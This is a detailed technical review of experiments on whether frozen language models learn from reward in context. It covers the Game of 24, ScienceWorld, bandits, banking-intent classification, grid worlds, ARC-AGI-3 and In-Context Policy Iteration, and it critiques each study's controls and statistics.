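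One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might start with 10 − 4 = 6, continue with 13 − 6 = 7 and finish with 9 × 7 = 63, which misses the target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempted the puzzle and scored each step, giving 3 if the remaining numbers could surely still make 24, 1 if they probably could, and 0 if they could not. The next prompt showed these scores beside the steps. The scores added no outside information because the same model had produced them, but with them in the prompt, the model didn't have to judge its old steps again while it worked on a new answer.

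In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the rewards came from the environment. The agent moves between rooms, handles objects and earns points for completing parts of the experiment, up to 100. GPT-4.1 mini played all 30 tasks.

Song and colleagues compared the loop with three other ways of using many attempts on one problem. Best-of-N samples answers independently and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer in words and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each scored attempt and reads its reflections before trying again.

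| Method | Game of 24, solved | ScienceWorld, points |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reward loop, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Reward loop, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

The gains were less even on competition mathematics, which Song and colleagues tested with open models. On problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, the loop raised Qwen3-32B's score from 9% to 33%, compared with 23% for Reflexion. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, the loop tied with Reflexion on the tournament problems and scored 80% on AIME, another American competition, below Self-Refine's 83%.

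The table shows the best attempt so far on each problem. A Game of 24 problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts solved it, which favours methods that produce varied attempts. The exploration instruction explicitly tells the model to vary its attempts, whereas Best-of-N samples repeatedly from the same distribution. Some of the increase from 49% to 90% could therefore come from trying more kinds of solution, without any learning from the scores.

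### The case for reinforcement learning at inference

To test whether the improvement came from learning or only from the variety of attempts, Song and colleagues set every reward to 0, kept only the three most recent attempts, or gave only the exploration instruction and no rewards. Each change lowered the best score reached. Using only the exploitation instruction, with the true rewards, worked about as well as the full method. The weak result of exploration without rewards is evidence against variety explaining all of the improvement.

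They concluded that reinforcement learning emerges inside the model during use. They called the evidence a "duck test": the loop improves with experience and gets worse without reward or with a short memory, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would.

The ablations do not isolate the effect of the reward well enough to support that conclusion. In the Game of 24, a reward of 0 means "impossible", so a prompt in which every reward is 0 marks good first steps as dead ends rather than withholding the reward. The exploration-only run omitted both the rewards and the instruction to build on a good attempt. A cleaner control would keep the instructions and remove only the reward lines.

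Another experiment used abstracts the model could not have memorised. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent samples scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. The reward loop was still improving after 200 attempts and reached 0.59.

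Only the reward carried information about the hidden abstract, so this is better evidence of learning from reward than the puzzle results. However, ROUGE recall does not penalise extra words, so a model can score higher by writing more or by combining words from its earlier attempts. On this task, Song and colleagues compared the loop with other methods but not with the same loop without rewards.

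Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, which control how much each part of the text influences the processing of later parts. They showed the model old attempts with reward labels of 1 or 10 assigned at random, and measured how much attention each of 2,048 heads paid to each attempt. Attention varied with the label in 597 heads, when about 102 would be expected by chance. High-reward attempts got more attention in 249 of the 597 heads, and low-reward attempts in the other 348. The model therefore processes the numbers, but the test did not measure whether they changed its answers.

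### Early failures to explore

Song and colleagues explicitly instructed the model to explore. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that earlier frozen models often failed to explore on their own in bandit problems. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long superseded. In their main task, one of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, and the model had 100 pulls to find the best arm.

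Without exploration, an agent can permanently abandon the best arm. Suppose a greedy agent tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward. The best arm gives no reward on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four arms gives a reward on its first pull with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$. If both happen, the best arm's average is 0 and the rewarded arm's average stays above 0, so the agent never tries the best arm again. This happens in at least $0.4 \times 0.87$, or about 35%, of runs, however long they last.

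GPT-4 behaved much like this greedy agent. In more than 60% of its 500-pull runs with the plainest prompt, it stopped choosing the best arm early on and never chose it again. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, spreading their pulls almost evenly over the arms.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in many ways, and only one combination of model and prompt explored well. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave each arm's pull count and average reward instead of the raw list of pulls. Over 200 pulls, this version earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but the same prompt with the raw list failed.

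In a bandit, an arm's average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of its state-action value. The one prompt that worked therefore mixed two methods, since the program computed the values and the model only had to use them to choose an action. This approach is harder to use in a task with many states, where the agent may visit each state only once or twice, too few times for a reliable average.

### Letting the program filter the attempts

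Monea and colleagues, in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studied tasks that also last one step but have a different input each time. In one of them, a bank customer writes a message such as "It declined my transfer", and the model must assign it one of 77 labels. The program then tells the model in a sentence whether its label was right, without giving the correct one. It adds the message, the label and this feedback to the context before the next message arrives.

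The models did not learn effectively when the context held all past attempts, but they learned well when the program kept only the correct ones. The most stable version, Stochastic ICRL, included each correct attempt with probability 0.1, so the prompt varied from one message to the next. This version raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the banking messages from 6.2% to 72.2%.

The filter helps because a correct attempt gives the label for that message, while a wrong one rules out only one label and leaves 76. But the filter also handles most of the learning from reward. Every example left in the prompt is correct, so the model can treat them as ordinary solved examples and ignore the rewards. The model still has to find correct labels before the filter can keep them, which is why the method needs random variation.

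One comparison tests whether the models themselves use the verdicts. When examples were sampled at random without filtering out the failures, the models still improved, but less than with successes alone. When the verdicts were removed, the models gained almost nothing over having no examples, and inverted verdicts were no better. The models must therefore have used the verdicts to tell good labels from bad ones, though they made poor use of the bad ones.

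Monea and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless codes, so that a model could not guess a label from its name. With 150 such codes, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the program kept its successes. Without rewards, it did not improve. These results show that the whole system needed the reward, and the program's filter was a large part of that system.

### Card games and grid worlds

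Episodes with several steps bring back the problem of delayed reward. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) tested GPT-4o on three small tasks common in reinforcement learning research. In Blackjack, the model draws cards or stops. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid without stepping into a hole and earns 1 at the goal. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and delivers them, losing 1 point per step and 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place.

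The program placed every state, action and reward from 100 practice episodes into the prompt, then tested the model on 100 further episodes. In one control, it replaced the rewards with random values, and in another, it gave the model no earlier episodes. The table also includes results for PPO, the standard algorithm that supplied Lee and colleagues' labels, trained on 100,000 practice episodes.

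| Average reward | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, true rewards | 0.20 | 0.66 | −697 |
| GPT-4o, random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −808 |
| GPT-4o, no earlier episodes | −0.07 | 0 | −569 |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |

Frozen Lake gives the clearest sign of learning from reward. GPT-4o reached the goal in about two thirds of episodes with true rewards and never with random ones. However, random rewards also kept the model from reaching the goal during practice, so its final prompt contained no successful route to copy. A control that kept the successful episodes and falsified only their rewards would have shown whether the model was using the rewards or copying a successful route.

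Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger note that GPT-4o needed 100 practice episodes where PPO needed 100,000, but GPT-4o's successes may have come on an easier version of the game. In the standard version, the ice is slippery, so moves often go in the wrong direction. The PPO agent took about 35 steps per episode, as one would expect on slippery ice. GPT-4o averaged 6.4 steps, and the shortest route takes six, which leaves hardly any room for slipping.

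The Blackjack score is also too high to come from skill alone. The game favours the dealer even against perfect play, and results vary so much that an average over 100 hands has a standard error of about 0.09.

In Taxi, GPT-4o never delivered the passenger. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so GPT-4o's score of −697 means that about 66 of them were illegal attempts to pick up or drop off. PPO did not deliver the passenger either, but it learned to drive around and avoid the pick-up action. The long record of failures in GPT-4o's prompt made it worse, since it made only about 52 illegal attempts per episode when the prompt contained no earlier episodes.

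The results also depended on a script that translated the state into words. Frozen Lake reports the player's position as a single number, such as 6, which the script converted to a row and a column. GPT-4o's average reward during practice reached 1 after 32 episodes with the translation, but only 0.55 by the end with the raw number. Once the model found a route, it repeated that route and stopped looking for a better one.

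### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

Kwon and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of a reward from the effect of the attempt that earned it. Most used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python programming problems. The model writes a program, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. The next prompt repeats the problem and includes the model's earlier programs and their rewards.

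The prompts differed only in the reward shown. For a program that passed 90% of its tests, they were:

- True: 0.9.
- Flipped: 0.1, so that the best programs carry the lowest rewards.
- Random: a value drawn from the rewards that occurred in the experiment.
- Missing: the program with no reward at all.

Qwen-3.5-9B improved whether the rewards were true, random, missing or flipped. A model that learns to favour highly rewarded actions should do best with true rewards and badly with flipped ones. With true rewards, Qwen clearly beat a version that saw no earlier attempts, but it improved nearly as much with random or missing rewards. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse on the programming problems but still far better than the version without earlier attempts. The curves for true, random and missing rewards were also close in ScienceWorld.

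These comparisons have wide confidence intervals. On HumanEval+, the model scored 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.130. In ScienceWorld the difference was 2 points, with an interval from −7 to 11. Kwon and colleagues accurately describe the conditions as indistinguishable, but the intervals include effects large enough to matter in practice.

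#### Counting problems with a fixed memory

When attempts accumulate in the prompt, altering a reward can change the next attempt and so every later prompt. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every condition used the same five attempts. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, then sorted the 360 model-problem pairs by average score.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
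|---|---|---|
| No improvement over a prompt without attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and true rewards beat both | 14 | 3.9% |

The 213 pairs that did not improve are not evidence about whether the models used the rewards, because there was no gain to explain. These pairs were most common among the weaker models, making up 50 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B compared with 21 of 60 for GPT-5-mini. Among the 147 pairs that did improve, true rewards did best in 14, or about 10%.

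Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the scheme counts a tie as evidence that the reward doesn't help. If a model solves a problem every time in all conditions, the pair goes into the middle row, even though no reward could have raised the score.

Such ties were probably common. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, the true-reward prompt would beat the other two by luck in about a third of cases, and in more than a third of the cases where it had also beaten the baseline. That would be at least 49 of the 147 pairs, but the observed count was 14. True rewards could also have lowered scores, but ties are the more plausible explanation. The count doesn't measure how often a reward helps when there is still room for improvement.

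When the results of the accumulating experiment are sorted in the same way, about half of the MBPP+ problems that improved did best with true rewards, far more than 3.9%. With only three runs per condition, this is weak evidence of an effect.

#### How often the model repeats an old program

In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues measured copying. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem and calculated how likely it was to write one of them again. They then removed that program from the prompt and recalculated. For a program $\tau$ in a memory $M$, the effect of showing it is

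$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid M \text{ without } \tau)$$

averaged over the tokens of the program. The task description and instructions are the same in both terms. A value of 0.416 means that each token becomes about 1.5 times as likely on average.

| Reward shown | Effect for the worst program | Effect for the best program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
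| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| Flipped for this program | 0.474 | 0.145 |

Every change is in the direction reinforcement learning predicts. A true low reward makes the worst program less likely to reappear, and a false high reward makes it more likely. But the largest effect of adding a reward is 0.058, about a seventh of the 0.416 effect of showing a program.

The 14% depends on comparing a reward with no reward. Switching from the true reward to the flipped one changes the effect for the worst program by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing that program. In its actual output, the model wrote the best program in 1.1% of samples without any memory. Showing the program raised this to 1.8%, and adding the true reward raised it to 3.0%, so the reward had the larger effect. For the worst program, showing it raised the rate from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the true reward lowered it only to 2.5%.

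The best-supported result is that the model often repeats failed programs. It repeated a program from its memory in 34% of samples, compared with 16% when it hadn't been shown any of them. Setting all the rewards to 0 lowered the rate only to about 27%, and an instruction to try a different direction left it near 30%. Position mattered much more, since moving the best program to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3% to about 13%. Replacing the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong cut the overall repetition rate to about 12%.

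#### Damaged attempts

Kwon and colleagues also tested altered versions of the model's earlier attempts. On MBPP+, the model averaged 0.245 with its own earlier programs in the prompt, 0.243 with the middle lines of each program shuffled, 0.251 with lines from different programs mixed, and 0.242 with a random token inserted. With attempts at a different problem, it averaged only 0.122. They argue from these results that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt and not on its meaning.

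The damage stopped the code from running but left it mostly readable. A program with its lines out of order still contains the useful lines, and one stray token doesn't hide them. The same model had also failed to benefit from a fixed memory on 22 of the 30 MBPP+ problems, so there was little benefit to lose.

### Explaining the conflict over ScienceWorld

Song and colleagues found that ScienceWorld scores fell when they set the rewards to zero, but Kwon and colleagues found no clear change on ScienceWorld when they randomised or removed the rewards. The difference can't be explained only by the zeros being false, since random and flipped rewards are also false and did little harm.

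Song and colleagues' prompts include a reward after every action. In one example, two failed attempts to change the state of water ended with totals of 71 and 69. These totals are almost equal, so they give the model little information, but the reward of 66 for focusing on the water shows which action earned most of the points. Kwon and colleagues' instructions instead describe each past episode with its total return, so their model had to infer which of many actions had mattered.

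The studies also used different models. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini. Kwon and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-9B and repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and both models had to reply with a single action and no explanation. None of the six models in their full study is known to have more than 100 billion weights, and they say that very large models remain untested. Model size could matter, since Monea and colleagues saw larger models learn more from the same kind of feedback.

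Two side experiments by Kwon and colleagues suggest that results depend on how the rewards are presented and whether the model reasons before answering. When they replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words, from "failure" to "success", flipping the rewards noticeably hurt performance. In the programming tests, when the model could write a short thought before answering, it repeated the best program in 5.7% of samples and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% when it answered at once. Reasoning may have helped the model use the rewards, or it may have helped it recognise the better program by reading the code. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no version with reasoning but without rewards.

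The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues' method beat Self-Refine, the next best method, by 5 points. Kwon and colleagues' confidence interval for the benefit of true rewards extends to 11 points, so their study could have missed a 5-point effect.

Across all these experiments, rewards mattered most when nothing else in the context showed which attempts were good. A bank message labelled with a meaningless code looks the same whether the code is right or wrong, and the models learned nothing from it without a reward. A capable model can judge a Python program by reading it, so a reward of 0.9 adds little. Kwon and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can improve over repeated attempts while making little use of its rewards, but weaker evidence that models cannot use rewards when nothing else indicates which attempts were good.

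### Learning unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

By late 2026, the strongest models were far more capable than those in the experiments above. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether they can learn a game by playing it. Each game appears as a 64×64 grid of coloured squares. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that the player must infer both the rules and the goal. The player sees the new state after each action, and an attempt at a level ends in completion or "game over". Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 private ones, with 55 kept for the organisers' own evaluations and 55 for a competition.

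The score measures how much experience a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, scores each completed level by dividing a human player's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, the level scores 25%. Actions taken to find out the rules count as much as actions taken to carry out a plan.

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Scores then rose within months.

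| Model | Month, 2026 | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the higher scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2.

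The two setups differ in what stays in the context. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the official setup. The change of setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points with the same weights. Much of what the model learned about a game was therefore in the text that the program kept or threw away.

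These scores contradict any general claim that frozen language models cannot explore. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which a player could hardly do without working out the rules quickly. But exploration is easier in these games than in a bandit, because the model sees a whole picture after each move and can learn from it what the move did, whereas pulling a bandit's arm returns only a single noisy number.

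For the same reason, the scores do not measure how much the models learn from reward. The closest thing to a reward is the signal that a level is complete or the game is over. This signal must help somewhat, because it confirms a guess about the unstated goal. But, as in ORBIT's maze, a model can also learn from what it observes, such as that a key opens a door. Measuring the reward's contribution would require hiding or falsifying the end-of-level signal while leaving the pictures unchanged, as Kwon and colleagues did with test scores.

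The scores also don't show where the ability came from, since the developers may have trained the models on interactive games beforehand, as ORBIT did with Qwen3. The benchmark records only actions, so a model can finish a level in fewer moves than a human without producing an estimate of any move's value.

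## Estimating values by simulating what happens next

In-Context Policy Iteration (ICPI) estimates state-action values by using a frozen language model to simulate what happens after each available action. The model predicts one step at a time until the simulated episode ends. The program, rather than the model, then calculates each action's value by adding up the predicted rewards, counting later ones less, and takes the action with the highest value. Brooks and colleagues released the method in 2022 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

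The main experiments used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the program kept no table of values. It learned only by storing every step the agent took in an experience memory. For each decision, it estimated values afresh using prompts built from that memory.

### Four predictions for each simulated step

A reinforcement learning method is model-based if it plans with predictions of the environment, and model-free if it estimates values without such planning. Brooks and colleagues chose the model-based approach because a simulated episode shows the reasoning behind a value. They compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes down intermediate steps before it answers.

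To value an action, the program starts a rollout in the agent's current state with that action. At each simulated step, it asks the model four questions:

1. Does the action end the episode?
2. What reward does it earn?
3. What is the next state?
4. Which action does the agent take there?

The program repeats the questions for the new state and action until the model predicts that the episode ends. If the predicted rewards are $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(T)}$, the estimated value is

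$$\hat{Q}(s, a) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1} r^{(k)}$$

The first three predictions form a world model, a stand-in for the real environment. The fourth comes from the rollout policy, which controls the simulated agent. After one rollout per action, the program picks the action with the highest estimated value, breaking ties at random, and takes it in the real environment. It adds each finished episode to the memory.

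ICPI therefore includes action prompting, since its rollout policy is a frozen model that outputs the next action when prompted with past behaviour. But the program uses these actions only in the simulation, and chooses the real action by comparing the simulated total rewards.

This procedure takes many more model calls than plain action prompting, which takes one per decision. On the eight-state chain, one decision can take up to 3 actions × 8 steps × 4 predictions = 96 calls, and an eight-step episode can take up to 768. In a task with four actions and the same time limit, one decision can take up to 128 calls.

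### Drawing the prompts from the memory

Because Codex specialised in code, Brooks and colleagues wrote the prompts as short Python statements. A move to the right from state 2 of the chain looks like this:

| Line in the prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `assert state == 2 and state != 4` | The agent is in state 2, which is not the goal |
| `state = right()` | It moves right |
| `assert reward == 0` | It earns nothing |
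| `assert not done` | The episode continues |

The comparison with 4 in the first line is a hint. Brooks and colleagues added hints because Codex could not reliably predict rewards, endings and next states on the harder tasks. The program supplies the hint for real experience, but during a rollout the model has to write one for each state it predicts.

Codex could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so the program selects examples for each question.

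| Prediction | Examples from the memory | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | Steps with the same action | Equal numbers of steps that ended an episode and steps that did not |
| Reward | Steps with the same action and the ending just predicted | Equal numbers for each reward value |
| Next state | Steps with the same action that did not end the episode | None |
| Next action | Stretches of states and actions from the eight most recent episodes | None |

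Matching examples by action keeps irrelevant ones out of the prompt. If the simulated agent tries the goal, the prompt includes only earlier attempts at the goal, not moves to the left or right. The order of the questions also matters, because the predicted ending determines which examples are included in the prompt for predicting the reward.

Balancing keeps rare outcomes from being left out of the examples. Suppose the memory contains eight tries at the goal, seven with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. A small random sample could miss the success, so the program copies the successful step until there are seven of each. Without balancing, the examples for predicting endings could also all be steps that did not end an episode, and the model would almost always predict that the episode continues.

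However, balancing removes information about how often each outcome occurs. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 on 10% of pulls and another does so on 60%. Once each arm has produced both outcomes, balancing gives both arms a reward prompt with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the prompts no longer indicate which arm is better. This problem did not arise for Brooks and colleagues because the state and action determine the reward in their tasks.

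To simulate the next action, the program uses sequences of several steps because they show a policy's logic better than isolated moves do. It uses recent episodes because they usually come from better policies.

### The chain before and after the first success

At first, every reward example in the memory is 0, so the model should predict a reward of 0 at every step. All three actions then tie, and the agent picks one at random.

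Random play soon finds the goal on the chain. In *LLMs Can Implement Policy Iteration*, the slides for their conference talk, Brooks, Walls and colleagues explain that the agent starts each episode in a random state. If moving against an end of the chain leaves the agent in place, a random agent is equally likely to be in any of the eight states at each step. It is in state 4 with probability 1/8 and tries the goal with probability 1/3, so each step has a 1-in-24 chance of success, and the first success takes 24 steps on average.

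After that success, balancing makes the rewarded try half of the examples for "try goal". The hint also sets it apart, since its first line marks the state as equal to 4 and the failed tries are all marked as unequal. The effect on the next decision depends on where the agent is:

- In state 4, the rollout for "try goal" ends at once with a reward of 1. The rollout policy plays no part, so the agent can choose correctly even if that policy is poor.
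- In state 3, the rollout for moving right reaches state 4, where the rollout policy must choose "try goal". If it does, the estimate is 0.8. If it wanders off, the estimate may be 0.
- In state 2, the rollout policy must get two actions right in a row, moving right and then trying the goal, for an estimate of 0.64.

Good behaviour can therefore spread outwards from state 4, as in exact policy iteration. It can also spread faster, because the model may generalise from one successful walk to states where the agent has not yet acted well.

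Brooks and colleagues show a set of rollouts that went wrong. The agent was in state 5, one step to the right of the goal. In the rollout for moving left, Codex correctly predicted that the agent would reach state 4, but the rollout policy then moved right, back to state 5, and tried the goal there for a reward of 0. In the rollout for moving right, the simulated agent went to state 6 and tried the goal there, which also gave 0, as did trying the goal immediately. The three actions tied, so the agent had to choose at random, even though moving left is worth 0.8 under the best policy.

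Codex predicted every state, reward and ending in these rollouts correctly. The estimate of 0 is the true value of moving left for an agent that then follows the rollout policy. But the real agent would compare the three actions in state 4, and once the memory contained a success, it would probably try the goal. The rollout policy therefore made moving left look worse than it was for the real agent.

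### Why better play produces better rollouts

The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, which leads to better episodes. The program stores these in memory and later uses them to prompt the rollout policy, so the simulated agent also plays better. Actions that lead towards a reward then get higher estimates, and the agent's choices improve again.

This cycle rests on an assumption. When a prompt contains episodes from several policies, Brooks and colleagues expect the model to act roughly like an average of those policies. Write $\bar{\pi}$ for this blend and $\pi'$ for the policy that takes the best action according to $Q_{\bar{\pi}}$. If the values are exact, then

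$$V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_{\bar{\pi}}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

In ordinary policy iteration, the new policy is at least as good as the previous one. Here it is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the blend, which may be worse than the agent's latest policy. Suppose the agent has just learned to walk to the goal, but in six of the last eight episodes it tried the goal too early. In a rollout from state 2, the simulated agent is likely to try the goal in state 3, so moving right gets an estimate of 0, although the agent's latest policy would have earned 0.64. The estimates improve as new episodes replace the old ones, provided the agent keeps producing good episodes.

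ICPI corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. If the model overestimates an action, the agent takes it, receives less reward than predicted, and records the result. But the agent avoids actions the model underestimates, so it gathers no evidence against those estimates. ICPI explores only when estimates tie or when a prediction happens to vary, so an underestimate can persist.

### Six small tasks

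Brooks and colleagues tested ICPI on the chain and five other tasks.

| Task | What earns a reward | Actions | What the hint shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Trying the goal in state 4 | 3 | Whether the state is 4 |
| Distractor Chain | The same, but each observation includes a second, random number | 3 | Whether the true state is 4 |
| Maze | Reaching the goal on a 3×3 grid with obstacles | 4 | Whether the square is the goal |
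| Mini Catch | Having the paddle under a falling ball when it lands | 3 | Whether the paddle is left of, right of or under the ball, and the ball's height |
| Mini Invaders | Shooting two descending aliens, for 1 point each | 3 | Where the ship is relative to each alien |
| Point-Mass | Bringing a moving point to rest between −2 and 2 | 2 | Where the point is relative to −2 and 2, and whether it is at rest |

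They measured regret against an optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.8, scaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and ran each method with four random seeds. ICPI was the only method that learned a good policy on all six tasks, going from random to nearly optimal play within hundreds of steps. PPO, the standard algorithm that needed 100,000 practice episodes in the card-game comparison, took several thousand steps to learn even simple tasks. So did tabular Q-learning on all but the simplest, even with a well-chosen learning rate.

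Learning with a table is slow largely because each state is learned separately. The Distractor Chain has 8 × 8 = 64 possible observations and three actions, so the table has 192 values to fill in. A language model can detect that the second number never matters. In Point-Mass, the starting position can be anywhere from −6 to 6, rounded to two decimals, which gives about 1,200 possible starts, so an agent seldom sees the same one twice.

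Another baseline, the Matching Model, isolates this ability to generalise. It runs the same algorithm as ICPI but replaces the language model with a search through the memory. To predict a reward, for instance, it finds the most recent step with the same state and action and returns that step's reward. If it finds no match, it stops the rollout. The Matching Model did not learn good policies on all six tasks, which is good evidence that Codex did more than retrieve stored experience.

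Some of that advantage may come from the hints. In Mini Catch, the hint gives the position of the paddle relative to the ball, which is nearly all an agent needs to play well. A table that recorded only this relation would have three states and three actions, or nine values to learn. Brooks and colleagues do not report results for a tabular learner that received the hints. They also tried several versions of the hints on the harder tasks, so those results partly reflect tuning on the tasks. With only four runs per method, small differences between the curves mean little. Brooks and colleagues call the results "quite modest" in the preprint.

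### The same model, asked for actions

The baseline closest to action prompting is called "No arg max". It prompts Codex with successful episodes and takes the next action Codex generates, without simulation or value estimates. Brooks and colleagues set a reward threshold for each task, and only episodes whose total reward exceeded it went into the prompt. The agent acted at random until it had three successes.

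The threshold gives this baseline an advantage because the program uses it to choose which episodes to copy. Monea and colleagues' experiments with bank messages showed how much such a filter can help. ICPI may have had a similar advantage. In the description of the method, the rollout policy's prompts come from the most recent trajectories, but the description of the experiments refers to the eight most recent successful ones. If the experiments used only successful trajectories, ICPI also needed a definition of success.

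The period of random play is a disadvantage. On the chain, a random agent needs 72 steps on average to collect three successes, while ICPI can start to improve after one success, or about 24 steps. The regret curves count all of those steps, so ICPI would have a head start of about 48 steps even if both methods acted equally well afterwards.

In Mini Invaders, the baseline seems never to have consulted the model. It acted at random until its third successful episode, and Brooks and colleagues report that it had experienced only one or two by the end of training, so its result reflects random play. ICPI learned to shoot one alien and then built on that to shoot both. This is good evidence that ICPI can learn from partial success, but it doesn't show how well Codex would have chosen actions directly.

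The baseline also treats all successes alike. On the chain, an agent that wanders for six steps before trying the goal in state 4 passes the threshold, and so does one that walks straight there. Copying the detour adds to regret because delay lowers the discounted return. ICPI compares discounted returns, so it can favour the shorter route.

Besides choosing the final action differently from ICPI, "No arg max" runs no simulations, has no failed attempts in its prompts, and starts using the model later. A fairer test would give both methods the same memory, let both use the model from the first episode, and include all attempts and their rewards in the action-prompted model's prompts, as Song and colleagues later did. It would also report the number of model calls, since ICPI can need 96 times as many as the baseline for a decision on the chain.

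On these tasks, simulating outcomes and acting on the totals took fewer real steps than waiting for three random successes and then imitating them. The comparison does not show that asking for values generally works better than asking for actions.

### Removing parts of the method

Brooks and colleagues also tested four variants of ICPI. Three each left out one component, either the hints, the balancing, or the matching of examples to the question. The fourth prompted the rollout policy with 16 recent episodes instead of 8. Some of these variants did as well as the full method on several tasks, but none did so on all six. Brooks and colleagues had no time to search for the best number of episodes, so they chose 8 by intuition.

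Another experiment, run only on the chain, replaced each of the four predictions in turn with a random valid answer. ICPI failed to learn in all four cases. The failure with random rewards is unsurprising, since they carry no information about the goal, but the failure with random actions needs an explanation.

Even for a random agent, the exact value of moving towards state 4 is always higher than that of moving away from it, so a single improvement step using exact values would produce the best policy for the chain. But ICPI runs only one rollout per action. A random agent goes on to earn the reward in about 44% of rollouts after a move from state 3 to state 4, but in only about 2% after a move from state 0 to state 1. Far from the goal, nearly all rollouts therefore return 0 and the actions tie. Averaging many rollouts would reveal the difference, but would multiply the number of calls.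 With one rollout per action, ICPI needs a rollout policy that already plays fairly well.

### Five language models

Brooks and colleagues ran the same method with five models.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Mostly English text, some code | Little beyond the chain |
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | Code | Little beyond the chain |
| OPT-30B | 30 billion | Mostly English text | Little beyond the chain |
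| Codex, smaller version | Undisclosed | Code | Inconsistent |
| Codex, largest version | Undisclosed | Code | Good policies on all six tasks |

In several cases, the smaller models failed to pick up the logic of successful episodes, so their rollout policies chose poor actions. InCoder's failure suggests that training on code was not enough. Brooks and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed in their training data. They conjectured that larger future models would improve on Codex in a similar way, and expected stronger models to depend less on the exact wording of the prompt.

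### When the estimates are unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Brooks and colleagues argue in their preprint that rollouts give unbiased Monte Carlo estimates if the model can infer the environment's transitions and the policy's action probabilities. With such estimates, ICPI would carry out policy iteration, which provably converges. Their slides call the estimates unbiased without stating this condition.

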